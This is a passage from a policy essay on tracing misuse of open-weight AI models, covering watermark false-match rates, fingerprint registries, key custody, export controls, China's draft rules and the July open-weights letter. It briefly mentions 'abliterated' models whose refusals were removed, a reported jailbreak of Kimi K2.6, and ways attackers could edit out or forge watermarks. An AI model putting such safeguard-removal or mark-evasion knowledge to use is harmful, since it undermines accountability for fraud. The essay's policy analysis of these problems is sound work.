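Suppose the registry covers 1,000 models and each test has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false match. A text that came from none of them will still match one model on average, and the chance of at least one false match is:

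1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A true match can easily get lost among the false ones. Suppose investigators submit 100 texts, half of them from a registered model, and the watermark survives users' changes half the time. If each text also produces one false match on average, investigators will get about 25 true matches and 100 false ones, so only one match in five is right.

A stricter test, with a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, would cut the false matches from those 100 texts to about one in total. The required score would rise from about 3.1 to 4.3. Because scores grow with the square root of the text's length, a mark of the same strength would need nearly twice as much text. Investigators could meet that requirement with 40 emails but not with one. Someone would also have to check that the false-match rate holds for scam emails, which tend to resemble one another.

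Alternatively, investigators could search the registry with half the emails and test any matching models again on the other half. In the Heron case, the expected score for each half is about 3.6, slightly above the original threshold. If the two halves are independent, a false match would have a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing the second test.

Even a correct match may not narrow the search much. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Alibaba's Qwen family has over a billion downloads and is the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. If Qwen carried a watermark that survived in models derived from it, a match would still leave a very large number of possible users.

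### Who holds the keys

Fingerprints calculated from weights, such as HuRef's, don't need a secret key. Anyone can compute them from a published model, so a registry could list them publicly, but they would be useful only after police had seized a copy of the model. Watermark keys and secret questions would be harder to include because they lose much of their value if hostile users learn them.

Each developer could keep its own key and answer requests from investigators, so that a break-in at one company would expose only that company's key. But investigators would have to send the hospital's emails, which may contain the names of staff or patients, to Heron's developer in China. The developer would also learn what American police were working on. It might give a false answer to protect its reputation, and nobody else could check it.

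A central registry would remove the need to send evidence to developers, but one break-in could expose 1,000 keys. The registry could split each key between two institutions so that neither could run a test alone. Developers could also publish a dated hash of each key at release, which would prove the key's age in court without revealing the key.

Open access to the detector would help attackers edit out the mark, but if only the police have access, a defendant can't challenge the result. Under a sensible compromise, a few approved laboratories would run a limited number of tests, log each one, and repeat any test if the defence asks. The log would need protection, since it would reveal open investigations.

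If a key leaks, the provider of a hosted model can switch to a new one the same day, but Heron's developer can't change the copies people already have. Anyone with the leaked key could forge the mark in text from another source, so a match would be weak evidence unless investigators could show that the text was older than the leak. The registry would have to announce leaks promptly, even though this would tell attackers which marks no longer worked.

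### Possible duties and what they would cost

A registry works only if developers contribute to it, and investigators can trace an attack to a customer only if companies keep records. Governments could require both. Casper and colleagues list related measures, including customer checks, incident reporting and staged release, in which a developer gives partial access before publishing the weights. The table shows what I expect each duty would cost.

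| Duty | Privacy | Research | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register fingerprints before release | Makes anonymous publication harder | Little effect if filing is automatic | Easy for one model, heavy if every altered version counts |
| Release in stages | Developer may read early users' prompts | Outsiders wait or need approval | Must build or rent a hosted service |
| Mark each early recipient's copy | Ties a file to a named person or group | Discourages sharing with colleagues | Cheap to add, but needs careful records |
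| Keep records at model repositories | Download logs show what millions of people are interested in | May deter work on sensitive models | Volunteer-run sites may close |
| Identify cloud customers | Creates stores of identity documents for thieves to target | Delays students and foreign researchers | Raises costs for small hosts and their customers |
| Share incident reports | Reports may name patients or staff | Mostly helpful | Takes staff time |

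Registration would take the least work if it applied only to large original models. Models derived from these usually inherit the fingerprint in their weights, so registering them separately would add little. There are also many of them. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals someone has removed. States could hardly rely on the people who make these models to register them.

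Staged release helps more against dangerous abilities than against fraud. Casper and colleagues note that it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its safeguards, or its plans, before the weights become public. Copy marks also make sense at this stage, while there are few recipients. But delaying open release can also delay independent safety research, such as the work that the open release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed on a model close to the frontier. The earlier stages also don't help the hospital once Heron is public.

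Repositories could keep records of uploads without keeping download records for long. Fairly few people upload models, they do so publicly, and upload histories can show where an altered model came from. Download logs cover millions of private individuals and would rarely identify an attacker.

Customer identification would have helped most in the rented-server version, but only if it covered small rentals. A rule aimed at customers who rent thousands of chips would miss a group that needs one or two. Without a threshold, hosts would have to check the identity of every student who rents a graphics card for an afternoon, and the group could still use a stolen identity. A reasonable compromise is for hosts to verify payment details and keep sign-in records for a fixed period, without inspecting what customers run.

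These checks belong with hosts rather than with people who download weights. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check their customers, "destroying the core of open access". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also urges policymakers to focus on the firms that provide access to models.

Of these duties, incident sharing probably does the most good for the effort. If the Ohio hospital quickly circulates the false bank details and the sender's address, other hospitals can block the same fraud, whichever model wrote the emails and wherever it ran. Reports should leave out patients' names and label any suspected model as unconfirmed. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a much worse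 attack.

In the United States, duties that apply before publication also raise a free-speech problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, class restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, meaning official control over something before it is published. They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect the weights themselves. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers this unclear and argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. A duty to file a fingerprint on the day of release would probably be easier to defend than a duty to wait for permission.

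### What export controls can still reach

Export controls can't retrieve Heron from the group's computer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Published weights are clearly a poor place to apply controls. In January 2025 the US government created an export category for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Perkins Coie, it covered only closed models. Tech Policy Press says that the Commerce Department doesn't currently enforce it, and that open-weight models were left out because containing them after publication is impractical.

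A government that can't control the model file can still restrict the sale of chips, as well as hosting, technical support or custom fine-tuning for a particular foreign organisation. It can also try to control the next version. Old copies keep working but gradually fall behind, which matters to a user who needs the latest hacking ability but matters little to someone writing fake invoices.

Chips give Washington some influence over what Chinese developers can publish in future. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and argues that Chinese developers couldn't keep up without American help. This influence mostly applies before a model exists, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

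A state could also sanction a developer. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was considering sanctions against Chinese makers of open models over the alleged theft of American technology. Sanctions could deter American companies from dealing with the developer, but would also give it less reason to help the Ohio investigators. Just Security notes that export controls also do little about misuse at home, and the three people who defrauded the hospital might live in Ohio.

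None of this would work unless other countries applied similar controls. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, how multilateral export standards apply to AI models is open to interpretation.

### Why Chinese developers matter

A registry without Chinese models would miss much of what people use. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That figure gives some idea of the gap, but it covers only one service and includes hosted use, so it doesn't measure hostile use.

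Developers may not cooperate with investigators. The security company Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot AI to a way of getting Kimi K2.6 to produce dangerous information and had received no reply. One unanswered report doesn't establish a pattern, but a developer that ignores a warning about its own model may also ignore a foreign detective's question about 40 emails.

Beijing has begun to collect records of its own. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a 16 October 2026 announcement that proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list and required exporters to register transfers of them immediately. According to The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, exporters have to disclose the technology, the parties, the destination, the end use and the value. These requirements suit a sale to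 one customer, but it's hard to see what a developer would enter as the destination and end use of a file that anyone can download.

The draft would cover models trained on important Chinese data and models that meet any of several thresholds. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* gives these thresholds as 10²⁶ computing operations, 2 trillion weights or a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not apply to hosted access. The Indian Express reports that widely adopted open-weight models would get "automatic licensing", a quick procedural approval. Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

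If Beijing wanted to help trace misuse, it could ask developers to file a fingerprint with each registration. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it plans to, and The Indian Express reads the order mainly as a tool of control and leverage. A model the size of Heron would also be far below the threshold for weights. An agreement limited to fraud might be more realistic than one covering espionage or military use, because Chinese hospitals presumably receive fake invoices too, and neither government gains from protecting the senders.

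### The July letter and its critics

The best-known case against restricting open models is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter from 24 July 2026. IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026) reproduces the letter with more than 70 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Microsoft later put the total at more than 270. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or services that benefit from open models, but the early list also includes OpenAI, which the same article describes as lobbying for more restrictions.

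Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let a university or a small company use an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and they let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The June shutdown of Fable 5 had just shown why avoiding that dependence matters.

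The signatories concede that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience after its break-in is good evidence for this. The signatories also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The letter also compares open models with open-source software, where public inspection has helped people find and fix flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true," he replied, according to CBS News. Amodei has a commercial interest in closed models, but the comparison with software does have a weakness. Someone who runs a flawed web server has a reason to install a fix, because the flaw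 mainly endangers him and his customers, while a criminal with an old model whose safeguards fail has good reason to keep it.

Open weights let outside researchers find flaws in safeguards, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR. This helps people learn which safeguards work, and developers can apply those lessons to their next model, but it doesn't repair the copies already in use.

Other critics accept most of the letter but object to its conclusion. A Tech Policy Press article on the government's AI risk reviews calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but argues that rejecting a ban doesn't mean exempting open models from duties to reduce risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also seeks a middle ground between open and closed models, because released models can't be recalled and existing rules aren't equipped to handle the risks.

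The signatories could reply that American rules would mostly push users elsewhere. Another Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models without slowing Chinese progress. That is a strong argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against a fingerprint filing that takes a large developer an afternoon or against sign-in records at a cloud company, and the letter doesn't discuss either measure.

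The harder disagreement is over whether a government should be able to block a model's release after testing it. The case for this is reasonable when a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since a mistake would be permanent. But this power would not have protected the hospital, because the group only needed Heron to write a convincing email about an invoice, and no sensible reviewer would reject a model for being able to do that.
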